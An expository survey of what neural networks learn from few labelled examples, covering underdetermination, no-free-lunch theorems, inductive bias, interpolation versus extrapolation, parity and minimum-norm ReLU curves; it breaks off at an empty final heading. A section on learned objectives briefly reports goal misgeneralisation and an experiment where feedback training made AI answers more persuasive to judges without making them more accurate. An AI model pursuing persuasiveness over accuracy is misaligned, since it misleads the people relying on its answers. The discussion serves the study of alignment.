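# What neural networks learn from a few labelled examples: interpolation and the complexity of learned objectives

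## The problem of filling in a function from a few answers

In supervised learning, a computer program builds a function from examples of its correct answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the correct answer for that input. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for undergraduates, uses the standard example of telling dogs from cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers (red, green and blue for every pixel), the label is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the task is to find a good map from the 30,000 numbers to 0 or 1. This map isn't known in advance, so the program has to build it from a training set, a finite set of pictures with their labels, and the map should also work for all other pictures.

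A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function. Training usually starts from random weights and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After enough steps, the network may give the right answer on every training example, which is called zero training error. A function that reproduces every training label exactly is called an interpolator, though the word also has looser senses.

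Zero training error doesn't show that a network can label new pictures. A list of the training pictures with their labels also has zero training error, but it can't label a new picture. For this reason, as Hanada explains, people hold back some labelled pictures as a test set and judge the network on those.

### Five labels, eight functions

As a small example, suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, and five of them have labels.

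| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | none |
| 010 | none |
| 011 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | none |
| 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 |

Lin, in *Feasibility of Learning*, a lecture from National Taiwan University, uses the same construction with different labels. A function on these inputs is a choice of 0 or 1 for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions in all. Each label rules out half of those that remain. Five labels therefore leave 256 / 2⁵ = 8 functions, one for every way of filling the three gaps:

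| Output at 001 | Output at 010 | Output at 101 | A rule that gives these outputs and fits all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the first bit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 if the first bit is 1, or if the third is 1 and the second is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 if the first bit is 1, or if the second is 1 and the third is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 if the first bit is 1, or if the other two differ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the first bit, except for a 0 at 101 |
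| 0 | 1 | 0 | the majority among the first bit, the second bit and the third bit flipped |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the first bit, flipped whenever the third is 1 and the second is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 everywhere except at 000, 011 and 101 |

Suppose the labeller intended the rule "output the first bit". The rule "first bit, or third bit without the second" agrees with it on all five labelled rows and on the unlabelled inputs 010 and 101. The two rules differ only at 001, where the intended rule gives 0 because the first bit is off, and the longer rule gives 1 because the third bit is on and the second is off. This makes 001 a distinguishing input, an input on which two functions that fit the training data give different outputs. Someone who trains on the five rows and tests only on 010 and 101 cannot tell which of the two rules the network has learned.

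Even a single artificial neuron can compute different functions with zero training error, depending on its three weights. The neuron multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5. Real training replaces this sharp cut-off with a smooth curve so that the loss has a slope to descend. With the weights (1, 0, 0), the neuron computes the first bit, which matches every label. With (2, −1, 1), the sums on the five labelled rows are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 2, so the labels are again all correct, but the sum at 001 is 1 and the neuron outputs 1 there. With (1, 1, −1), it computes the majority rule in the table, which also matches every label.

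A learning problem is underdetermined when several different functions agree with all the training labels. If there are two possible labels, each additional unlabelled input doubles the number of functions that fit, and in a space of pictures made of 30,000 numbers each, nearly every input is unlabelled. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear*, a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, that infinitely many functions reach the lowest possible training loss when the outputs can be any real number.

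Practical networks seem able to express many functions besides the sensible ones, so their limits probably don't rule out most of the rivals. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Popular networks that do well on the true labels also fitted the random ones almost perfectly, even though there was no pattern left to learn.

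### Why no learner can do without a bias

People fill gaps like these all the time and barely notice. Lin gives his students a puzzle in which (5, 3, 2) gives 151022, and asks what (7, 2, 5) gives. The designer's answer is 143547, which is three numbers written side by side: the first number times the second (14), the first times the third (35), and the sum of those products minus the second number (47). Lin marks "there is no 'correct' answer" as the right reply. This strict view is hard to fault. Someone who insists on 143547 is relying on a sense of which rules are natural, and that sense does not come from the one example.

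A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples. This definition comes from Mitchell in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins quote it in a survey of the subject. The term implies no criticism. In a neural network, the bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the way gradient descent changes those weights, and the point at which training stops. A bias can also be a simple tie-break. A procedure that prefers small weights will choose (1, 0, 0) over the other two settings of the neuron above, because the squares of its weights sum to 1, while those of the others sum to 6 and 3.

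Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish this bias from regularisation, in which the learner accepts some errors on the training labels in exchange for a simpler function. Interpolators all fit the training labels perfectly, so there is no such trade-off, and the bias only determines which one the learner picks.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out the idea that a careful enough learner could do without any bias and let the data decide. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version that averages a learner's error on the unlabelled inputs over all possible functions, weighted equally. For every learner and every training set, the average is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible labels. With two labels that is 1/2, the same as guessing. The three-bit table shows why. At 001, four of the eight fitting functions output 0 and four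 output 1, and the same holds at 010 and at 101, so any way of filling the gaps makes 1.5 errors out of three on average. That includes "output the first bit" and the rule that gives the opposite answer on each unlabelled row. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first has the lower error off the training set as there are on which the second does. This remains true when one learner selects methods by how well they predict held-back data and the other selects the method that predicts worst.

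The theorem is correct, but its equal weighting of all functions is a strong and strange assumption. Lattimore and Hutter observe that it makes training data worthless as evidence from the outset: after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be exactly as likely as a blue one. Almost all of the functions in the average have no pattern, unlike the functions people train networks to learn. The theorem still shows that a learner does better than chance only if its bias suits the functions it actually meets. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concluded that anyone who fits a neural network to data and trusts it elsewhere is assuming something about the physical world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) defends one such assumption, that the problems people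 care about share a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it.

Even a good bias can fail if the labelled examples are badly chosen. Lattimore and Hutter consider all sixteen strings of four bits, with "the first bit" as the true function, and a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits. Suppose the learner gets labels for only the eight strings that begin with 0. Every label is 0, so the simplest fit is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings get labels, the same learner will very likely find the true function. Lattimore and Hutter add that, strictly, the example needs a larger set of strings for "simplest" to have a stable meaning.

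Random sampling also gives a different kind of guarantee, which is the main reason machine learning works as well as it does despite the eight functions. Lin uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for a function fixed before N labelled inputs are drawn independently from a distribution, the error rate in the sample differs from the error rate over the whole distribution by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²N). With 1,000 test pictures and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%. The function must not depend on the sample, so the test set has to be separate from the training set. The guarantee covers only average error on inputs from that same distribution. If strings like 001 never appear in the test set, both of the rules that disagree on 001 will pass the test.

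### Training, intended and learned objectives

So far the function has only sorted inputs into two classes. The consequences of getting it wrong change when it scores possible actions or answers, or when it steers what a system does. Such a function is called an objective, but that term is used for three different things.

The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. In the three-bit case, it could be the number of labelled rows that a function gets wrong, which is 0 for all eight functions in the table. The intended objective is what the developers wanted the labels or rewards to convey, here "the first bit". The learned objective is what the trained system scores highly or acts to satisfy, which could be any of the eight.

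The training objective can differ from the intended one even before a network is involved. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use the name "alignment problem" for this mismatch between what people want and the stand-in that a model learns from. Their main example is a self-driving car whose developers want safe and comfortable driving. They have no formula for that, so they reward the car for predicting what human drivers did. Suppose one model is slightly better at predicting where people drift on a wide road, and another is much better when a rare hazard appears. Wide roads make up most of the data, so the first model can get the better training score even though it is far more dangerous, and more data of the same kind would not fix this.

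Their smaller example has a different structure. A cow detector trained and evaluated on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. As at 001, every label in the training set can be right, yet both "cow" and "grassy background" fit the labels.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls the two failures goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the goal given to the system is an imperfect proxy for what people wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In the three-bit table, a mistaken label of 1 at 011 would be misspecification, while five correct labels and a wrong output at 001 would be misgeneralisation. The two are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table, because one can always describe a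 missing label as a fault in the specification.

Learned objectives take three forms below. The first is an explicit reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate network, the reward model, on people's judgements of answers, then use its scores to train the main system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses that this reward model is only a learned proxy for human preferences, so a gap remains between its scores and the developers' real goal. Anyone with access can still inspect the function by giving it an answer and reading the score, though nobody can do this for every possible answer.

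The function can also be a rule for answering questions. A model trained on questions with approved answers might learn to give the correct answer or the answer that the approver would find convincing, and the two can coincide on any question the approver judges correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which training on feedback made the answers of AI systems more persuasive to the people judging them, without making those answers more accurate. The two rules differ on the questions that evaluators judge wrongly, which are also the questions for which correct labels are hardest to get.

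The last form is a goal inferred from behaviour. The same review describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "get to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, but they required different behaviour once the coin moved. This form calls for some caution because observers can't read the goal off the agent as they could read a score off a reward model. They must infer it from a handful of episodes, which leave the goal underdetermined just as the training rewards did. A walk to the old location, for example, fits both "get to that spot" and "repeat the usual route".

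How much this should worry a developer with few labels depends on how trained networks behave away from the labelled examples. The number of functions that fit can't settle the matter, because a strong and suitable bias would make seven of the eight irrelevant. One question is whether networks mostly interpolate, filling the gaps with something close to the labelled answers nearby. The other is how complex the learned functions are, and whether "the first bit" has any real advantage over longer functions that also fit.

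## What it means to say that a network interpolates

The claim that neural networks only interpolate is usually a criticism. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states it strongly, saying that a network reproduces its training data and learns nothing beyond it. Other researchers reject this just as strongly. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "interpolate" for three different properties.

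In one sense, a network interpolates if it fits the training labels exactly, as all eight functions in the three-bit table do. Much of the mathematical literature, including Belkin's survey, uses the word this way. Many large networks do interpolate in this sense, but it concerns only the inputs that already have labels. Describing what a network does on new inputs requires a different sense of the word.

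### Inside the convex hull

To interpolate usually means to estimate a value between known points, and to extrapolate means to estimate one beyond them. In many dimensions, "between" needs a definition, and it usually means inside the convex hull of the points. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

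Suppose the training inputs are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 1) lies inside, because it is half of (0, 0) plus a quarter of each of the other two. The point (3, 3) lies outside, because it would need weights of 3/4 on both (4, 0) and (0, 4), which add up to 1.5 when the total must be 1. Whether a prediction counts as interpolation depends only on the positions of the inputs, not on the labels or the network.

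Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training points. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and each added dimension gives more directions in which this can happen. They cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that another random point falls inside their hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, the threshold has 459 digits.

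Real images aren't distributed like random points in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested images from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cut patches of increasing size from the centre of each image and counted how many test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches, then did the same with shrunken versions of whole images. The share inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of dimensions and became negligible well short of full size. Their largest patches had 147 dimensions, about a fifth as many as a full MNIST image and less than 1% as many as an ImageNet one.

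Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked the full images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. They weren't very far outside. For CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the distance to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averages 10%.

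One objection is that a network makes its decision from a list of learned features rather than directly from the pixels. The test images might fall inside the hull in that feature space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this using 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen features of the 512 in ResNet18, an image network already trained on ImageNet.

| Share of test images inside the training hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
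|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 features, almost no images were inside except some of the digits. Training doesn't seem to have helped, since 30 random mixtures of the raw pixels kept more images inside, 15% for CIFAR and 22% for ImageNet. Yousefzadeh similarly found that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside when represented by the 64 features just before a trained network's output.

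If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, networks do not mostly interpolate on images. They can come closer to doing so on tables with few columns. In a credit-risk dataset, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found only 54% of the test cases outside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models in use today extrapolate, and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. The evidence supports both conclusions, but extrapolation in the hull sense can't be evidence that a network has learned a rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) counts among the simplest classifiers, stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored input. This lookup would also extrapolate on every CIFAR-10 test image.

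Inputs outside the hull also include two cases that most people would want to distinguish. Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation, to new pictures of the kind a network was trained on, from extrapolation to a different kind of picture, such as a handwritten digit shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

### Between neighbours in a learned representation

People who call networks interpolators often use the word loosely, to mean that the network fills in smoothly between examples that are similar in its own representation. This view relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of one face under a moving lamp trace out a curve in pixel space.

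Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this defence. They generated data along a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull. Whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a winding curve can span a flat space of many dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but replies that the hull was drawn in the wrong space. For example, if the data lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a training example at each end, the hull of the two examples is the straight line segment between them, and the rest of the arc lies outside it. But measured by position along the arc, all of those points lie between the two examples.

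To find such coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then tried to reconstruct them. The classifiers kept their accuracy when the originals were replaced with reconstructions from only 4 to 8 numbers. In those few dimensions, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and the better classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

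With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so the two groups could be compared. Being inside made little difference to whether the classifier got an image right, and the distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor. The classifier was usually right about images outside the hull but close to a training example, and more likely to be wrong about images inside the hull but far from any example. Bonnasse-Gahot calls this local generalisation, a term taken from François Chollet. The pattern did not hold for some distance measures in the weakest classifiers, the simple networks on CIFAR-10.

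Yousefzadeh and Mollick had already objected to appeals to an "imaginary feature space" in which test images fall inside the hull, because they had looked for one in trained networks and found none. Bonnasse-Gahot produced one, but only for small networks on two easy datasets. The method also has a gap, because an autoencoder that preserves a classifier's accuracy on test images may not preserve its behavior on other inputs, where rival functions differ.

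*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) measures similarity without an autoencoder. Two inputs count as close if a small change to the weights that changes the output on one also changes the output on the other. A network trained on handwritten digits classified printed ones fairly well for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, but poorly for 6, 7 and 9. Its accuracy was higher where the printed digits were closer to the handwritten ones by this measure.

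The manifold hypothesis is less settled for language models. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports that the vectors a model first assigns to pieces of text fail statistical tests of the hypothesis. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that result but finds low-dimensional structure in the later layers. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that a model's internal states follow during reasoning. That is few compared with the thousands of numbers in each state, but well above the 4 to 8 dimensions that put Bonnasse-Gahot's digits inside the hull.

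Freeborn's philosophical account, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), holds that both camps are probably right. On this view, most predictions extrapolate from the hull, and most are also close to interpolation on the manifold. This seems correct, since the two camps measured different things and their measurements don't conflict. But it doesn't settle which representation to use when judging whether a network interpolates, and the answer can depend on that choice.

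Freeborn uses an example from Gary Marcus in which the same failure can be one of interpolation or extrapolation, depending on how the inputs are represented. Marcus trained a network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed at interpolation. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1, so all odd numbers lie outside the convex hull of the training data and the network failed at extrapolation.

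### Parity, where every neighbour is wrong

Purely local filling-in does surprisingly well on the three-bit table. Suppose a lookup gives each unlabelled row the label of the labelled row that differs from it in the fewest bits, and settles ties by majority. The nearest labelled rows to 001 are 000 and 011, both labelled 0. For 010, the rows 000 and 011 outvote 110, which again gives 0. The nearest to 101 are 100 and 111, both labelled 1. These predictions match the intended rule, "the first bit", although the lookup doesn't contain that rule. Under the hull definition, every prediction about an unseen string of bits is extrapolation, because each corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners.

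Parity is the opposite case. The parity of a string is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so changing any single bit flips the label. If seven of the eight three-bit strings are stored and the last one is looked up, all three of its nearest neighbours have the wrong label. The same is true for strings of any length, even if only one string is missing. Ordinary language is a little like this too, because adding "not" to a request reverses what a good answer would be while changing almost no other words.

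Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, prove that a nearest-neighbour lookup that stores only bit strings must store all 2ⁿ of them to compute parity on n bits. Any string that differs from a stored one in a single bit has the opposite label, so it must be stored too, and repeating this step reaches every string. If the stored points can lie anywhere in space, n + 1 are enough, one for each possible count of 1s. For 20 bits, that is 21 points instead of 1,048,576.

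Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux prove a similar bound in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* for sums of smooth bumps of equal width centred on the bit strings. Computing parity on d bits this way takes at least 2^(d−1) bumps. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) extends the difficulty to all kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Such a method needs roughly 2^d examples to learn the parity function for every choice of which bits to count.

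Parity is not hard to learn in itself. If a learner already assumes that the answer is the parity of some of the bits, each labelled string gives one equation about which bits count. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) notes that Gaussian elimination then finds those bits from a number of examples proportional to the total number of bits.

A neural network that fits all its examples may or may not do well on new inputs. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that parity is hard to learn for the kernel that describes very wide, fully connected networks under certain conditions. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that whether gradient descent learns the parity of all the bits can depend on how the starting weights are drawn. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes an older calculation for a network whose output is the parity of its hidden units and which learns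 from a second network of the same design. The network fits its examples perfectly both below and above a critical number of them, but it does no better than chance on new inputs until that number is passed, when its error suddenly drops.

A network that gets parity right on unseen strings can't be interpolating between neighbours in the space of bits. It might be interpolating in a learned representation, such as the count of 1s, but this explanation can be given for any function. There is always a representation that includes the function's own output as a coordinate, and in that representation inputs with the same output are close together. The claim that a network interpolates locally is therefore informative only if the researcher fixes the representation and the distance before looking at the results, as Bonnasse-Gahot did.

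### Arithmetic beyond the training range

On a number line, the hull is the training range, and the labels may constrain the function very little outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates the sine near zero. Between −π and π the two differ by at most about 0.007, which a little noise in the labels would hide. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how many common networks continue in a straight line past the last training points, so a network trained on x² between −3 and 3 soon becomes inaccurate outside that range.

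Networks can sometimes extrapolate, for example by adding numbers longer than those they trained on. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) struggled to do this when they trained only on addition, but succeeded when they also trained on longer examples of related tasks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two other types of network on worked demonstrations with five-digit numbers, in which the network could use an external tool. The networks then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without the worked steps or the tool, they generalised to longer numbers little or not at all.

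In the most extreme case, reported in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), some networks trained on the individual steps of adding numbers with at most five digits later added 5,000-digit numbers, which can take about 50 million steps. Success varied between training schedules. The paper also constructs rival controllers for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce every training step, so the data alone didn't determine the general rule.

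These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a network learns nothing that applies outside its data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) also points to scientific applications in which trained networks generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply. A sceptic could still reply that decimal addition, done column by column, involves only 200 cases (two digits from 0 to 9 and a carry of 0 or 1), and short sums can cover all of them. A network that processes one column at a time would then encounter no new cases, however long the number, and could use a 200-row lookup table for each step. Whether this counts as interpolation depends on whether we describe the input as a whole sum or as a column.

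The successful networks needed something that led them to treat the problem column by column. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gave a small language model markers that line up the digits of the two numbers, but no instructions for carrying. The markers extended the range over which the model could add, and the paper attributes most of the gain to the inductive bias they supply.

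### Why interpolation doesn't settle complexity

A network can satisfy any of these definitions and still compute either a simple function or a very complicated one. For example, "the first bit" and "1 everywhere except at 000, 011 and 101" both fit the examples in the three-bit table exactly. Even knowing the function everywhere inside the hull wouldn't determine how complicated it is. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) shows that for a polynomial that separates two classes, infinitely many higher-degree polynomials nearly match it inside the hull but differ from it outside.

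Local filling-in seems more restrictive because it rules out functions that change between close neighbours without a label to mark the change, but the complexity of the remaining functions depends on the labels. Hajnal and colleagues show that for an odd number of bits, a lookup can compute the majority value of the bits from two stored strings, all 0s and all 1s. For almost all functions of n bits, it needs more than 2^(n/2)/n stored points (about 26,000 for 40 bits), even if the points can lie anywhere. Freeborn also points out that a lookup table's description grows with the amount of data it stores, even if the rule behind the data is short.

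"Choose the simplest function that fits" can reasonably mean choosing the smoothest function or the one computed by the shortest program, and these criteria can conflict. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with parity, which changes whenever any single input bit is flipped but can be computed by a very short program. A learner biased towards functions that change little between neighbouring inputs will avoid parity, while one biased towards short programs will find it early.

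## The curves that small networks draw between labelled points

For one small kind of network, the bias towards small weights can be translated exactly into a preference for certain curves. The network takes one number as input, gives one number as output and has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) computes max(0, wx + b), so its output is 0 on one side of the point x = −b/w and a straight slope on the other. The number b is the unit's bias, which has nothing to do with inductive bias. The network multiplies each unit's output by a further weight a and adds up the results, along with a constant c:

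f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + … + c

The graph of f is a chain of straight pieces that meet at kinks, with at most one kink per unit. With enough units, infinitely many such graphs pass through any finite set of labelled points. To choose among them, the theory assumes that the network has the smallest parameter norm of all networks that fit every label. Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, pushes training toward such a network, but whether training reaches one is a separate and harder problem.

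### What a bend costs

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) worked out which curves need only small weights in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* They measured the size of the weights as half the sum of the squares of all the weights a and w, leaving out the biases and the constant.

A single unit changes the slope of the curve by |a·w| at its kink. Doubling a while halving w and b doesn't change the function, so many pairs of weights can produce the same kink. The penalty on a pair, (a² + w²)/2, is smallest when a and w have the same size, and it then equals |a·w|. A kink that changes the slope by s therefore has a minimum penalty of |s|, wherever it is on the line. The minimum penalty for a whole curve is its total absolute change of slope, ∫|f''(x)|dx, which for a chain of straight pieces is the sum of the sizes of the kinks.

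There is one complication at the ends. Every unit is flat on one side and has slope a·w on the other, so the curve's slopes at the far left and far right add up to the sum of all the products a·w. The network can't cost less than the size of that sum. Savarese and colleagues prove that the exact cost is the larger of the two quantities:

cost = max( ∫|f''(x)|dx , |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| )

The line f(x) = x, for example, has no kinks but has a weight penalty of 2, because the network needs two units to represent it, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The theorem holds for any function of one input if the hidden layer can be as wide as necessary. Smooth curves can also have a finite penalty, since many units with tiny kinks can approximate them without adding to the total change of slope. Most later papers remove the boundary term by letting the network add a straight line without penalty.

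### Four labels and many cheapest curves

Suppose the labelled points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Any curve through them has an average slope of 1 between the first two points and −1 between the last two. Its slope must therefore drop by at least 2 along the way, so the total absolute change in its slope is at least 2.

Joining neighbouring points with straight lines reaches this minimum. The slopes are 1, 0 and −1, with a kink of size 1 at x = 1 and another at x = 2. A curve with a single peak also reaches it. This curve rises through (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), then descends through (2, 1), so it has one kink of size 2. Both curves have end slopes of 1 and −1, which cancel, so the boundary term is 0.

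The two curves agree on all four labels and have the same parameter norm, but at x = 1.5 one gives 1 and the other gives 1.5, so a preference for small weights doesn't determine which one a network learns. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives one of the curves with the smallest norm, if the slopes at the two ends are chosen well. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the smallest possible norm, 4.35, with different curves.

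*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes every curve that fits the labelled points with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting biases or an added straight line. The description is based on the line that joins neighbouring points with straight segments, and on which way that line bends at each point other than the first and last. Between two neighbouring points where the line bends in opposite directions, or where it doesn't bend at one of them, every such curve is straight. Between two neighbours where the line bends the same way, a curve may also bend that way, along any path between the joining segment and the extensions of the segments on either side.

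In the example, the joined-dots line bends downwards at both x = 1 and x = 2. The segments on either side, if extended, meet at (1.5, 1.5), so between x = 1 and x = 2 the optimal curves fill a triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). At x = 1.5, an optimal curve can take any value from 1 to 1.5. If the last label were 2 instead of 0, the line would bend down at x = 1 and up at x = 2, and every optimal curve would be flat between them.

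Hanin bounds the error of networks that fit the labels exactly with the smallest possible weight norm. If the labels are exact values of a function whose slope never exceeds L, taken at m equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, every such network stays within 2L/m of that function on the whole interval. No method that uses only the labels and L can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. With four labels and L = 1, however, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be much help.

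### Adding the biases to the penalty

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that whether the penalty includes the biases determines whether the answer is unique. They leave the straight line unpenalised but add each unit's squared bias, b², to the penalty. A unit with input weight w and a kink at x = t has b = −wt, so w² + b² = w²(1 + t²). A bend of size s at t therefore adds |s|·√(1 + t²) to the penalty, which increases as the bend moves away from zero.

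| Curve through the four points | Kinks | Value at x = 1.5 | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined dots, kinks at 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Flat top, kinks at 1.25 and 1.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.616 |
| Single peak at 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.606 |

The curve with a single peak has a slightly lower penalty than the other curves in the triangle. All of these curves have a total bend of 2, and the average position of that bend must be x = 1.5 for the curve to pass through both (1, 1) and (2, 1). Since √(1 + t²) curves upwards, spreading the bend out around 1.5 gives a higher penalty than putting it all there.

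Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum-norm curve is unique for every set of labelled points with distinct inputs, and that it has at most n − 1 kinks for n points. When the norm leaves out the biases, some minimum-norm curves have infinitely many kinks. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues had studied that case in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (2020) and found a formula for the smallest number of kinks that can fit a set of points. Wherever the joined-dots line bends the same way at k labelled points in a row, any fitting curve needs at least k/2 kinks there, rounded up. The four-point example has one such run with k = 2, so one kink is enough.

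The unique curve often, but not always, has this smallest possible number of kinks, so low norm and few kinks are different kinds of simplicity even in this setting. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the curve has the fewest possible kinks if no run is longer than three points, and they give a counterexample with a run of four.

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, describe the unique curve geometrically. It is always one of the curves that Hanin describes. Where the joined-dots line bends the same way at exactly two labelled points in a row, the curve extends the segments on either side of the pair until they meet. This produces the peak at (1.5, 1.5), which is higher than any of the labels. Such overshoot can become severe when the labels are noisy.

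Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden units to see whether including the biases in the penalty makes a difference in practice. With the biases included, the trained curve had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. With the biases left out, the curve was almost smooth in one place and had an extra kink in another. When the starting weights were small, though, both penalties gave curves with few kinks. They attribute this to gradient descent treating biases and weights alike, so that it tends to keep both small even when the penalty covers only the weights.

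### Past the last label

If the network has an unpenalized linear term, the results of Hanin and of Joshi and colleagues both show that all minimum-norm curves are identical outside the labelled range. They extend the first and last segments of the line that joins the labelled points. In the four-point example, every minimum-norm curve equals 3 − x from x = 2 onwards, so they all give −7 at x = 10, although every label was 0 or 1.

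This agreement isn't evidence that −7 is right. The labels don't constrain the value at x = 10, and the curve continues straight only because another bend would increase the penalty without improving the fit to any label.

The curve also depends on the free line. Suppose there are only two labels, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the original network has free biases but no free line. The straight line through both points has a penalty of 2. The curve max(0, x) has a penalty of only 1, and so does the curve that climbs with slope 1 until it reaches (1, 1) and is flat afterwards. Both have the lowest possible penalty, but at x = 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 1. Joshi and colleagues remark that the boundary term matters only in extreme cases, such as a very steep slope or very few points, but very few points is the case of interest when labels are sparse.

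### What training finds

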